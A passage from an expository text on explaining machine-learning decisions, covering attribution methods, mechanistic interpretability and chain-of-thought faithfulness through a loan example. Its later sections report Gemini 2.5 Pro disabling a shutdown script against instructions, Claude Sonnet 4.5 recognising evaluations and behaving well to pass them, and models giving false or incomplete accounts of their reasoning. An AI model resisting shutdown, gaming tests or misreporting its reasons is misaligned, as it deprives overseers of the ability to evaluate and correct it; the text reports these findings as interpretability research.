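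A change can also be small but out of the applicant's control. The woman whom the three-input network refused has late payments recorded at 0.5. If they stay on her record, she would score 0.73 even with no debt, and the bank would still refuse her. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several different counterfactuals and considering which facts a person can change.

Counterfactuals can also provide evidence of discrimination. In the law school example, the closest counterfactuals under the adjusted distance for the two Black students raised their exam scores and changed their race to white, so the network's predictions for them depended on race. The white students' counterfactuals changed only their exam scores, even though the same network made the predictions. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.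 An auditor can change the recorded race and rerun the model, but Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistics are probably better than individual explanations for finding systematic bias.

### How often the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used these methods at work. They found that 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One data scientist recalled a loan denial where one explanation counted a bankruptcy as a reason for the denial and another counted it as a reason against.

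The researchers then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient methods on four datasets. One of their measures, rank agreement, is the share of the top inputs that two methods place in the same position. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods scored below 0.1 on the top 11 words. The methods also disagreed more on a dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants with 20 facts each than on a dataset of criminal defendants with seven. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP, which both scored patches of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, scored single pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

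Krishna and colleagues also showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

The two-reason case shows that disagreement alone doesn't prove any of the methods wrong. But practitioners treat the scores as competing answers to the same question, which lets a company pick the explanation that suits it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that the methods agree more. If this training makes a model closer to linear, the methods may agree because most of them describe linear models correctly. Two methods can also agree and both be wrong, though, so an auditor still has to test them.

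### An impossibility theorem

Suppose a second lender refuses only people who have too much debt and have also missed a payment. The applicant could get a loan there by fixing either problem, while the first lender requires her to fix both. Yet the Shapley values are 0.5 and 0.5 at both lenders, so she can't tell from them whether she must fix one problem or both.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general result of this kind. Imagine an auditor who sees only an attribution and must decide whether the output rises or falls as one input increases near the applicant's value. Call her chance of being right about a model whose output rises the specificity, and her chance of being right about one whose output falls the sensitivity. Both are worst cases over all the models that behave in the given way. Then

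specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

She could reach a total of 1 by tossing a coin. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- **The method is complete and linear.** Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the average baseline output. Linear means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.
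- **The input can vary and the baseline reaches further.** The input can take a continuous range of values around the applicant's own, and the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood that the auditor is asking about.
- **The models can be complicated enough.** The class of possible models includes ones that behave in any chosen way near the applicant and are made of straight pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

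The proof works by changing a model's behaviour on inputs far from the applicant's. SHAP and integrated gradients depend on the model's behaviour between the applicant and the baseline, or at the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues can therefore construct a model that combines any behaviour near the applicant with any attribution, so the auditor can't infer that behaviour from the attribution.

This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that SHAP misdescribes a particular bank's network. Training could favour models that SHAP explains well. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and explained 20 cases per network. They tested whether the methods could identify which direction of change in an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients were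 close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

The theorem leaves several options open. Most attribution methods are correct for linear models, and gradients are reliable for sufficiently small changes. An auditor who can run the model can also skip the attribution and test the change directly. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many random trials it takes to detect that a model is sensitive to an input. If its output changes by more than ε somewhere within a distance δ, and never changes more than L times as fast as the input, then n trials detect this with a probability of at least

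1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n

For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, five runs are enough for a 92% chance. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that can change together, reaching about 20,000 for ten inputs. An open-ended search over all 40 facts on a loan application is infeasible without further assumptions. But one run is enough to check a bank's claim that it would have approved the woman if she had had half the debt and no late payments.

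### Models that are interpretable by design

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues for building models that people can understand. She argues that explaining opaque models instead is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause catastrophic harm. Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented LIME, acknowledge that an explanation often can't be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model. This supports Rudin's case, because a short scoring rule is its own complete description.

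*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and expresses doubt that high-stakes decisions ever require an opaque model. It recommends always trying to build an equally accurate interpretable model, and criticizes most developers for not trying.

One reply is that complex models are often more accurate on large modern datasets, as Lundberg and Lee point out. The evidence from lending is mixed, but a bank can measure the difference on its own applicants. Unless the opaque model proves more accurate, the bank has little excuse for using it, and even then it has to weigh the better predictions against the loss of reasons that people can check.

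Another reply is that a model can be readable in principle without anyone understanding it. Ribeiro and colleagues note that nobody can follow a linear model in which hundreds or thousands of inputs matter. Readable models can also mislead people. Krishna and colleagues cite a study in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at finding and correcting errors. Wachter and colleagues cite another, in which using mainly the inputs people considered fair made an algorithm slightly more racist and less accurate. A bank that uses a readable model therefore still has to test it.

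Rudin's proposal is harder to apply to language models, because nobody has a short rule for writing text. With Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues try to make part of a language model interpretable instead. The model has about 8 billion weights and learned from 1.35 trillion tokens. To train it, they built a library of more than 33,000 concepts, such as "Mediterranean cuisine", and labelled the training text with them. The main network passes its results through a layer of these concepts before the model chooses a token. The score of each possible token is then a sum:

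score = contributions of the concepts + a remainder

Because of the sum, the concept attribution predicts exactly how the score changes when someone changes a concept in this layer. The remainder measures how much of the score the concepts don't explain.

According to the company's own results, Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models, which used 2 to 16 times as much computation in training. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the concept layer, because training with less computation also makes a model worse. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the layer, over a thousandfold range of computation, and found that the layer reduced performance slightly, by an amount that didn't grow with scale. If that holds for much larger models, loss of accuracy is a weaker objection to this kind of design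 than it seemed in 2018.

Steerling-8B's explanations also have gaps. Its input attribution replaces one token at a time with a mask and records how much the score changes. This test is valid because the model was trained on masked text, but it is still a leave-one-out test. If the model followed the two-reason rule, masking only the debt or only the missed payment would not change the refusal, so both would again score about zero. The concept layer covers only the last step of the computation. It can show that a concept such as "missed payments" raised the score of the word "refuse", but not how the main network determined from the application that the concept applied.

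## Explanations drawn from a model's internal computation

An auditor has to look at a network's internal states to find out how it got from an application to a concept such as "missed payments". She can read all of them if she can run the model. David Bau, who studies neural networks at Northeastern University, told Mounk in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that neuroscientists can take five years to look at a handful of neurons, while computer scientists can look at billions of neural signals within minutes. The hard part is working out what the signals mean, which researchers call mechanistic interpretability.

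### Why single neurons rarely match single concepts

The obvious way to interpret a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most and look for what they have in common, but the results are often confusing. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* describes a much-cited neuron in an image model that responded to both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents each concept as a pattern across several neurons, so it can hold more concepts than it has neurons. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons allow only three such pairs, but 100 neurons allow 4,950. The patterns overlap, however, so if a text mentions a cat on a chair, all three neurons fire, including the two that together mean "bread". The scheme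 works as long as only a few of the possible concepts come up at once.

If this is right, asking what neuron 1 means is like asking what the letter "a" means. Researchers have to find the patterns first.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that looks for one chosen concept in a network's internal states. Researchers run the network on many examples with and without the concept, record the internal states h at some layer, and fit weights w and a constant b:

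probe score = w · h + b

The dot means the probe multiplies each internal number by its weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction in the space of internal states, and the score measures how far a case's internal state lies along that direction.

Suppose an auditor suspects that the bank's network with 40 inputs takes gender into account, although gender isn't one of the inputs. She trains a probe on applicants whose gender she knows, and it predicts the gender of new applicants correctly 90% of the time. The network's internal states therefore contain information about gender. But the network may not use that information, since spending patterns can reveal gender even if gender doesn't affect the score. Bau distinguishes the information a network has from the information it uses, and a probe tests only for the former.

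To answer the second question, the auditor has to intervene on the network's internal states. She can remove the gender direction from them, let the network finish its computation and see whether the refusal probability changes. If it does, the network was using something along that direction, but if it doesn't, the same information may still have reached the score by another route.

Researchers can steer a model by adding or subtracting a direction to change its behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because it had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising a test, the rate rose to about 8%.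 This is good evidence that recognising tests affected the results. The rate in real use could differ from 8%, because the steering only partly removed the recognition and may have disturbed other concepts that share the same neurons.

### Sparse autoencoders

With a probe, someone has to decide in advance which concept to look for. A sparse autoencoder searches for concepts without being told what they are. It is a small network that turns a model's internal states h into a longer list of numbers f, called features, and then tries to rebuild h from f:

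f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, as the three-input loan network does. Training adjusts the two sets of weights to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |f(i)|

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each case with only a few of them. In the example with three neurons, it would ideally learn one feature for "cat", one for "chair" and one for "bread". A person or a language model then reads the texts that activate each feature most and names the feature.

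The features were less clear-cut than researchers had hoped. According to Astral Codex Ten, a feature that seemed to mean "God" could fire on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes on text with no logical connection to God. Different teams also got different features from the same model.

Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders and were disappointed with the results. They had expected probes built on sparse features to perform better on unfamiliar data, but the probes mostly didn't. Results were similarly poor when researchers used the features to make models unlearn things. The team had measured its progress by how well the autoencoders reconstructed internal states, but it didn't know how small the reconstruction error had to be for the features to be useful.

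The autoencoders did help researchers discover things they weren't looking for. Researchers used them to find that models internally represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing. They also helped in an experiment where one group of researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and another group tried to find it without being told what it was. This is a demanding test of an explanation method because the investigators don't know the answer but the organisers do. An auditor could therefore use a sparse autoencoder to form suspicions, but she should test them by other means.

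### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a part of the network matters by replacing its internal states with those from another case. The three-input loan network has only two internal numbers, A and B, so we can try every combination. The refused woman had A = 1.9 and B = 0.8. The approved applicant with less debt had A = 0.6 and B = 0.

| Run | A | B | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
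| The refused woman | 1.9 | 0.8 | 0.90 | Refused |
| Her run with the approved applicant's A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.65 | Refused |
| Her run with the approved applicant's B | 1.9 | 0 | 0.81 | Refused |
| The approved applicant | 0.6 | 0 | 0.48 | Approved |

Starting from the refused woman and replacing one number at a time, the auditor finds that neither A nor B was necessary for the refusal. If she starts from the approved applicant instead, inserting either of the woman's numbers is enough to turn the approval into a refusal. Researchers call these two directions noising and denoising. For a part M of the network:

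noising effect = output on the original case − output on the original case with M from the other case

denoising effect = output on the other case with M from the original case − output on the other case

Noising tests whether a part is necessary, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient. An auditor who uses only noising and looks only at the decision could conclude that nothing inside this network mattered.

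In a language model, researchers patch larger parts, such as whole layers or attention heads (which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones). Exact patching requires a separate run for each part on each prompt, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients. This takes much less compute but is less accurate when parts interact.

### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing tries to map the whole route from a prompt to an output. The resulting attribution graph shows which internal parts affected which others, and by how much. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used it to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models. The method has five steps:

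1. **Train a replacement model.** Besides attention heads, each layer of a language model has neurons, which process each token's information. The researchers train a new set of features to compute the neurons' outputs from their inputs, with only a few features active at a time.
2. **Make it match on one prompt.** The features don't reproduce the neurons' outputs exactly, so the researchers add the differences back as error terms. They also copy the attention patterns from the original model and hold them fixed. On this prompt, the replacement model now gives the same output as the original.
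3. **Calculate the edges.** An edge connects one feature to a later one or to the output. Its weight is the activation of the source feature times the effective weight, which combines all the direct routes from source to target.
4. **Simplify the graph.** The researchers delete weak edges and group features that seem to do similar work.
5. **Intervene in the original model.** They suppress or replace a group of features and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

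The loan network is small enough to trace without a replacement model, and each edge in its graph is a product from its arithmetic. For example, the edge from A to the final sum is 1.9 × 1.2 = 2.28. The graph organises the arithmetic but doesn't explain it, because the auditor still doesn't know what A and B represent. In a language model, the features are supposed to supply that meaning.

The error terms stand for computation that nobody has described. Suppose a feature that makes the model write "Austin" receives 2.0 from a "Texas" feature, 1.5 from a feature for naming capitals and 1.5 from error terms. The contributions add up to the full input of 5.0, but 30% of it is unexplained. The graph also can't explain why the model attended to "Dallas" and not to some other word, because the method holds the attention patterns fixed.

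### How a model gets from Dallas to Austin

In the best-known case, the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answers "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude both worked out the state and used a direct association between the two cities. In their graph, features for "Dallas" activated features for "Texas", which combined with features for naming a capital and led to "Austin". A separate route ran directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

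Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, examined the same question in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta whose weights anyone can download. They used the model's own neurons in place of a new set of features. To score a neuron, they multiplied its activation by the gradient of the output with respect to it:

score(m) = m × ∂output/∂m

Here the output is the sum of the raw scores of the five most likely next tokens. Arora and colleagues kept neurons that contributed more than 0.5% of this total, and a program sorted them into 64 clusters. The researchers then switched off one cluster at a time. Most made little difference, but a few had clear effects:

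| Cluster switched off | Most likely answers |
|---|---|
| None | Austin, 96.5% |
| "Capital city first token" | Texas, 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | Austin, 52.7%; Oklahoma, 22.1% |
| "Not southern capitals" | Austin, 98.4% |

The second row is what we would expect if the model works out the state first. Without the cluster for capitals, it answers "Texas". This cluster is therefore the reason the model answered "Austin" rather than "Texas", which is a contrastive explanation. The third row fits this account less well, because switching off the "Dallas Texas" cluster greatly weakened the answer but "Austin" remained the most likely one. Either other clusters also carry information about Texas, or the model has a direct route from Dallas to Austin, as Claude does.

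### How often circuit tracing works

The Dallas example is one of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. An auditor who has to explain a particular refusal can't choose an easier prompt, so she should expect the method to fail more often than it succeeds. The Dallas question is also a single sentence, far shorter than a typical agent's transcript.

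When a graph does make sense, it may apply only to prompts very similar to the one that produced it. To explain a whole type of task, researchers average the scores over many examples and keep the strongest connections as a circuit. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show that this can merge unrelated mechanisms without anyone noticing. They measured how well a circuit C reproduces the behaviour of the full model G:

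faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(G) − m(∅)]

Here m is how much more likely the model is to give the correct answer than an alternative, and ∅ is the model with every part of the circuit disabled. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model. The researchers looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B for addition and for a memory task. In the memory task, the prompt lists the object in each box, and the model has to name the object in one of them. Each circuit kept 5% of the model's connections.

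| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The first two circuits fail on each other's tasks, so the model apparently adds numbers and remembers boxes in different ways. The circuit from the mixed examples scores well on both tasks, but 15% of its connections appear only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 28% in both. Someone who saw only the scores might wrongly conclude that the model has a single mechanism for both tasks.

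The same can happen within one task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks by changing the grammar, difficulty or subject matter, and compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the two circuits did, and in seven pairs neither did. They counted any loss larger than sampling noise as a failure, so some of the failures may be small, but others were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for recalling the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 when the prompt asked for the eighth item.

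If a bank presents a circuit as an explanation for its refusals, an auditor should therefore ask which applications the bank used to find it, then test it on applications that resemble the woman's. Rai and colleagues suggest grouping examples with similar attribution scores before looking for circuits. They treat the groups as hypotheses about different mechanisms, and researchers still have to test them.

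### Parts that back each other up

A network can also contain backup parts that take over when someone disables the main ones, so disabling a part that helped produce an output may leave the output unchanged. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it a moment later.

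GPT-2, an early language model, behaves similarly when it completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". One group of attention heads is mainly responsible for the answer "Mary", and a backup group takes over when researchers disable the first. Noising each group separately gives the main group a score of 0.14 and the backup group 0.74, so ranking the groups by score would put them in the wrong order.

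One solution, used by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, is to patch one group while keeping some of the later parts at their original values, so that those parts can't compensate. The researchers average the results over many choices of which parts to keep fixed. The main group's score then rises to 1.16, while the backups get 0.60.

Testing every combination of parts is impossible in a large model, so the researchers trained a program to find the combinations that matter most. They tested it on five tasks in GPT-2, a small Qwen model and Llama 3.1 8B, measuring how much of the behaviour disappeared when they disabled a circuit and how much performance on other tasks fell. On both measures, their method outperformed gradient-based methods and did at least as well as patching attention heads one at a time. The tests covered only attention heads, and the largest model has about 8 billion weights.

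If a developer switches off the part of a model suspected of causing a harmful action and the model takes the action anyway, that part may still have caused it originally, because another part may have taken over. The developer should check for this before concluding, as audits commonly do, that the suspected part was not the cause.

### Turning internal states into words

Researchers named the parts of a circuit by hand for the early graphs. Arora and colleagues automated the whole process. Their program records which input tokens contributed to each neuron's activation and which possible outputs the neuron made more or less likely. It groups similar neurons, and a language model writes descriptions of each group. Another model then predicts the original scores from only the descriptions and the texts. Descriptions that lead to more accurate predictions are judged better.

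Researchers grouped parts of the Dallas circuit by hand, and an expert and the program each described the groups. Their descriptions did about equally well at predicting which inputs mattered, with average correlations of 0.78 for the expert and 0.77 for the program. The program's descriptions were better at predicting effects on the output, at 0.81 compared with 0.65 for the expert's. The comparison somewhat favours the program, because it could submit the best of 20 attempts. Language models made the predictions being scored, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a person would understand the description.

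The researchers then applied their method to a safety problem. A user in a hurry tells Llama that its advice has been ridiculous and that five pills are left over from breakfast, and Llama sometimes recommends taking all five. Llama gave harmful advice in 28% of 50 trial responses. The researchers checked how that rate changed when they switched off a cluster of neurons or doubled its activation.

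| Automatic label of the cluster | Harmful advice with cluster off | Harmful advice with cluster doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first two clusters had large effects in the expected directions. The first responds to the word "pills" and makes harmful advice less likely, while the second responds to "ridiculous" and makes it more likely. This is a useful explanation of why the prompt works, although switching off the first cluster also made 21% of the responses incoherent.

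The labels of the other two clusters are misleading, so an auditor who read only the labels would get two of the four wrong. The harmful advice disappeared when the researchers switched off "Medication safety deflection", which sounds like something that prevents such advice. The rate of harmful advice doubled when they switched off "Unsafe pill advice framing", which sounds like a cause of it. The interventions still show what the clusters do in this prompt.

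Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, introduced in 2026, use a language model called the verbalizer to describe a model's internal states in words. A second model has to rebuild the states from that description alone, and training rewards descriptions that make this possible. The descriptions read like plain statements of what the original model was processing, so they appeal to auditors who can't interpret a graph.

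A good reconstruction shows that the text contains information about the internal states, but some sentences in the text may still be false, since the second model may rely on some phrases and ignore others. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of the internal states led to a given statement, and that the verbalizer can describe thoughts the model never had. Even an accurate description, like a probe, shows the auditor only what information was present. If it mentions a hidden motive, she still has to test whether removing the motive changes the model's behavior.

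### The dispute over full reverse engineering

Many researchers originally hoped to explain a whole model, not just single outputs. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, described the aim as a precise MRI that would fully reveal a model's inner workings. An auditor could then look up the reason for any decision.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped pursuing near-complete reverse engineering of models in 2025. Nanda and colleagues wrote that this goal still felt "far out of reach", although they didn't rule it out. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, summed up Nanda's view by saying that the most ambitious version of the project is probably dead. The team now chooses a practical problem, starts with the simplest method and measures success by whether the problem gets solved.

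An investigation of Gemini 2.5 Pro tested a suspected cause of the model's behaviour without examining its internal states. The model was solving maths problems and had been told that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they added to the instructions that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

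Critics of this approach think it gives up too much. One reply to the team's post argues that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted the uses of their discoveries, and that researchers who consider only plans they expect to work within ten years may miss the important ones. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* adds that if researchers judge every method by whether it beats simpler ones on a practical task, they won't necessarily keep the methods that produce understanding. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may lead to bigger breakthroughs, but reply that too many researchers already prefer it.

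Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, reopened the debate on 15 October 2026. He argued that most neurons have a clear meaning and that researchers had been using poor tools and descriptions. He thinks the neuron that responds to both foxes and cars detects pointed shapes. It also fires for cats' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. In a language model, he found a neuron that responded to "pr" and to seemingly random strings in web addresses. When he decoded the strings, he found words containing "pr".

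Cammarata thinks neurons pick up related meanings during training, so he doesn't claim that every neuron has exactly one. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's preliminary figures for Qwen3-32B. Roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (which count a neuron's positive and negative activations separately) have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

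These figures are hard to compare with earlier ones. In 2023, Cammarata and his colleagues at OpenAI could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. The sample is large enough that this isn't just luck, but the result depends on what counts as a main meaning and who decides. Mowshowitz considers the work important but says that the 1.7% and 90% figures aren't directly comparable.

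Some of the most enthusiastic reactions came from OpenAI employees, one of whom thought people might remember it as a major moment in scientific history. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had been discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire. Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic, according to a comment that Mowshowitz quotes.

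Nanda objects that knowing some of what each neuron does doesn't guarantee a complete picture, because neurons may do something different in combination. Arora and colleagues' work on Llama gives this some support. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers, and activations in later layers depended increasingly on text further back. A neuron's effects can also show up several tokens after it fires. So even if Cammarata is right about what individual neurons respond to, someone still has to work out how thousands of them together produced a particular refusal. His findings would give that person better labels to start from.

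Anthropic has moved closer to DeepMind's position. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that his team used to focus mainly on fully understanding neural networks but now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate why its models did something harmful, and the answer often depends on what the model was "thinking".

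Another reason is that written reasoning may become less useful as evidence. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If this continues, reading the reasoning will explain fewer cases like Gemini's, and investigators will have to rely more on internal states. They would most need interpretability techniques for large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of thought, but *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes DeepMind's warning that most of these techniques struggle in those cases.

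## A model's own account of its reasons

If the bank uses a language model to decide on loans, the auditor can read the reasoning the model wrote before its verdict. She can also ask the model afterwards why it refused the woman. Both accounts are fluent, but they relate to the decision differently.

Reasoning written before the verdict can help produce it. If the model writes "Her late payments suggest that she will default" and then "refuse", the sentence about late payments was part of its input when it chose "refuse". The reasoning is faithful only if the facts it cites are the ones that led the model to write it, and the text affects the verdict in the way it appears to. The auditor can check the second condition by changing the sentence to "Her late payments were minor", letting the model continue, and seeing whether it still refuses.

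When an auditor asks afterwards for an explanation, the model generates it by running again on a longer text that includes the application, the verdict and the auditor's question. Its attention heads may let it draw on internal states from the decision, but it could also make up a sensible reason from the application and the verdict. The explanation is faithful if it correctly identifies what would have changed the verdict. If it cites late payments, the auditor can remove them from the application and rerun the original decision to see whether the verdict changes. Passing this test doesn't show that the model has special access to its own workings, because someone who had read only the application and the verdict might have guessed the same reason.

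*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tested both kinds of account. The researchers inserted their own reasoning into models' chains of thought, which reliably changed the outputs. They then asked the models, in 30,000 cases, why they had left an expected item out of a list. The paper's title summarizes the result as "Models Won't Say So". The researchers counted an answer as an admission only if it gave the inserted reason and presented it as part of the model's own decision, so they treat their admission rates as lower bounds.

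### The hint experiment

To find out whether a model's reasoning leaves out something that mattered, researchers add a cause of their own:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

disclosure rate = switches where the reasoning mentions the hint / all switches to the hinted answer

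Suppose the bank's model approves 200 applications. The auditor adds the sentence "The branch manager expects a refusal" to each one, and the model refuses 80 of them. If its reasoning mentions the manager in 20 of these refusals, the disclosure rate is 25%. In the other 60, the reasoning might cite the applicant's debt or late payments, although neither has changed. Random sampling may cause some of the refusals, so the auditor should also rerun the applications without the added sentence. If the model refuses ten of them, chance could account for about ten of the 80.

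Turpin and colleagues ran an early version of this test in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They rearranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct answer was always "(A)". The models then chose "(A)" more often on new questions and wrote step-by-step arguments for it without mentioning the pattern. On one set of tasks, accuracy fell by as much as 36%.

Those models came before developers began training models specifically to reason in text. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) describes how Chen and colleagues tested two models with this training. According to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in an average of 25% of the cases where it had used it, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also rewarded the models for choosing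 wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers and didn't mention the hints.

More recent results are much worse for explanations requested after the model has answered. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) began each of 2,116 questions with a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. This made three small models give that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Each model then had to explain its answer.

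| Model | Type of account | Mentions the hint when the model followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reasoning before the answer | 25% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning before the answer | 39% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Explanation afterwards | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Explanation afterwards | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Explanation afterwards | 3.1% |

The last three models in the table are far smaller than the first two, so the table doesn't prove that explanations given afterwards are always worse. Eftekharizadeh also cut explanations off after 48 tokens, so longer ones might have mentioned the expert more often. Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert in 16.7% of the cases where it didn't follow the hint, a higher rate than when it did.

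The rates also vary with the setting. An earlier study summarised in *Lie to Me* (2026) found that three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, although it tested only one kind of hint. Preference cues are another source of variation, according to the title of *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026). The auditor therefore can't rely on a single percentage to decide how far to trust the bank's model.

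When a model's reasoning omits an influence, the rest of the reasoning can still be true. The manager's expectation might lead the model to write more harshly about late payments, and that harsher text might then lead to the refusal. The written steps would have affected the decision, but the text would leave out why the model took them. Zaman and Srivastava showed in 2026 that a hint can influence the reasoning without appearing in it, as Exame reports. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test passed other measures of faithfulness. I still think the hint test should count the omission against the explanation, because the applicant would want to know about the manager.

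### How a model adds 36 and 59

Hint experiments can show that an explanation left something out, but they don't show how the model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues' 2025 circuit-tracing study of Claude 3.5 Haiku includes a case where we can compare the model's explanation with the process that produced its answer.

When Claude adds 36 and 59, it uses two routes at once. One estimates the sum, and the other works out only the last digit, which must be 5 because 6 + 9 = 15. If the estimate narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

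Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of adding numbers internally. Its explanation describes a correct way to add the numbers, and most readers would believe it.

The auditor couldn't expose the mismatch by changing the numbers, because both methods give the right sum. But they would produce different mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85. If a researcher disrupted only the model's last-digit route, we would expect a number close to 95 with the wrong last digit. Claude's explanation therefore lets us predict the effect of changing the question, but not of changing the model's internal states.

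The schoolbook steps might have been faithful if Claude had written them out before answering, because it could then have used the written "carry the 1" when it added the tens.

Comparing an explanation with a circuit by hand takes too long for a chain of thought with hundreds of sentences. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to automate the comparison in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*. For each sentence, their program selects tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different token would have changed what followed. It traces the circuits behind those tokens and uses them to build a graph of how the sentences relate. It then builds a second graph from the model's internal states as the model processes the displayed sentences. The program treats a larger difference between the two graphs as stronger evidence that the reasoning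 is unfaithful.

The researchers report that their method outperforms existing ones on four datasets. But both graphs come from inside the model, and neither represents how a human reader would understand the sentences. A high score gives the auditor grounds to investigate, but it doesn't identify the real reason for the answer.

### What developers reported in 2026

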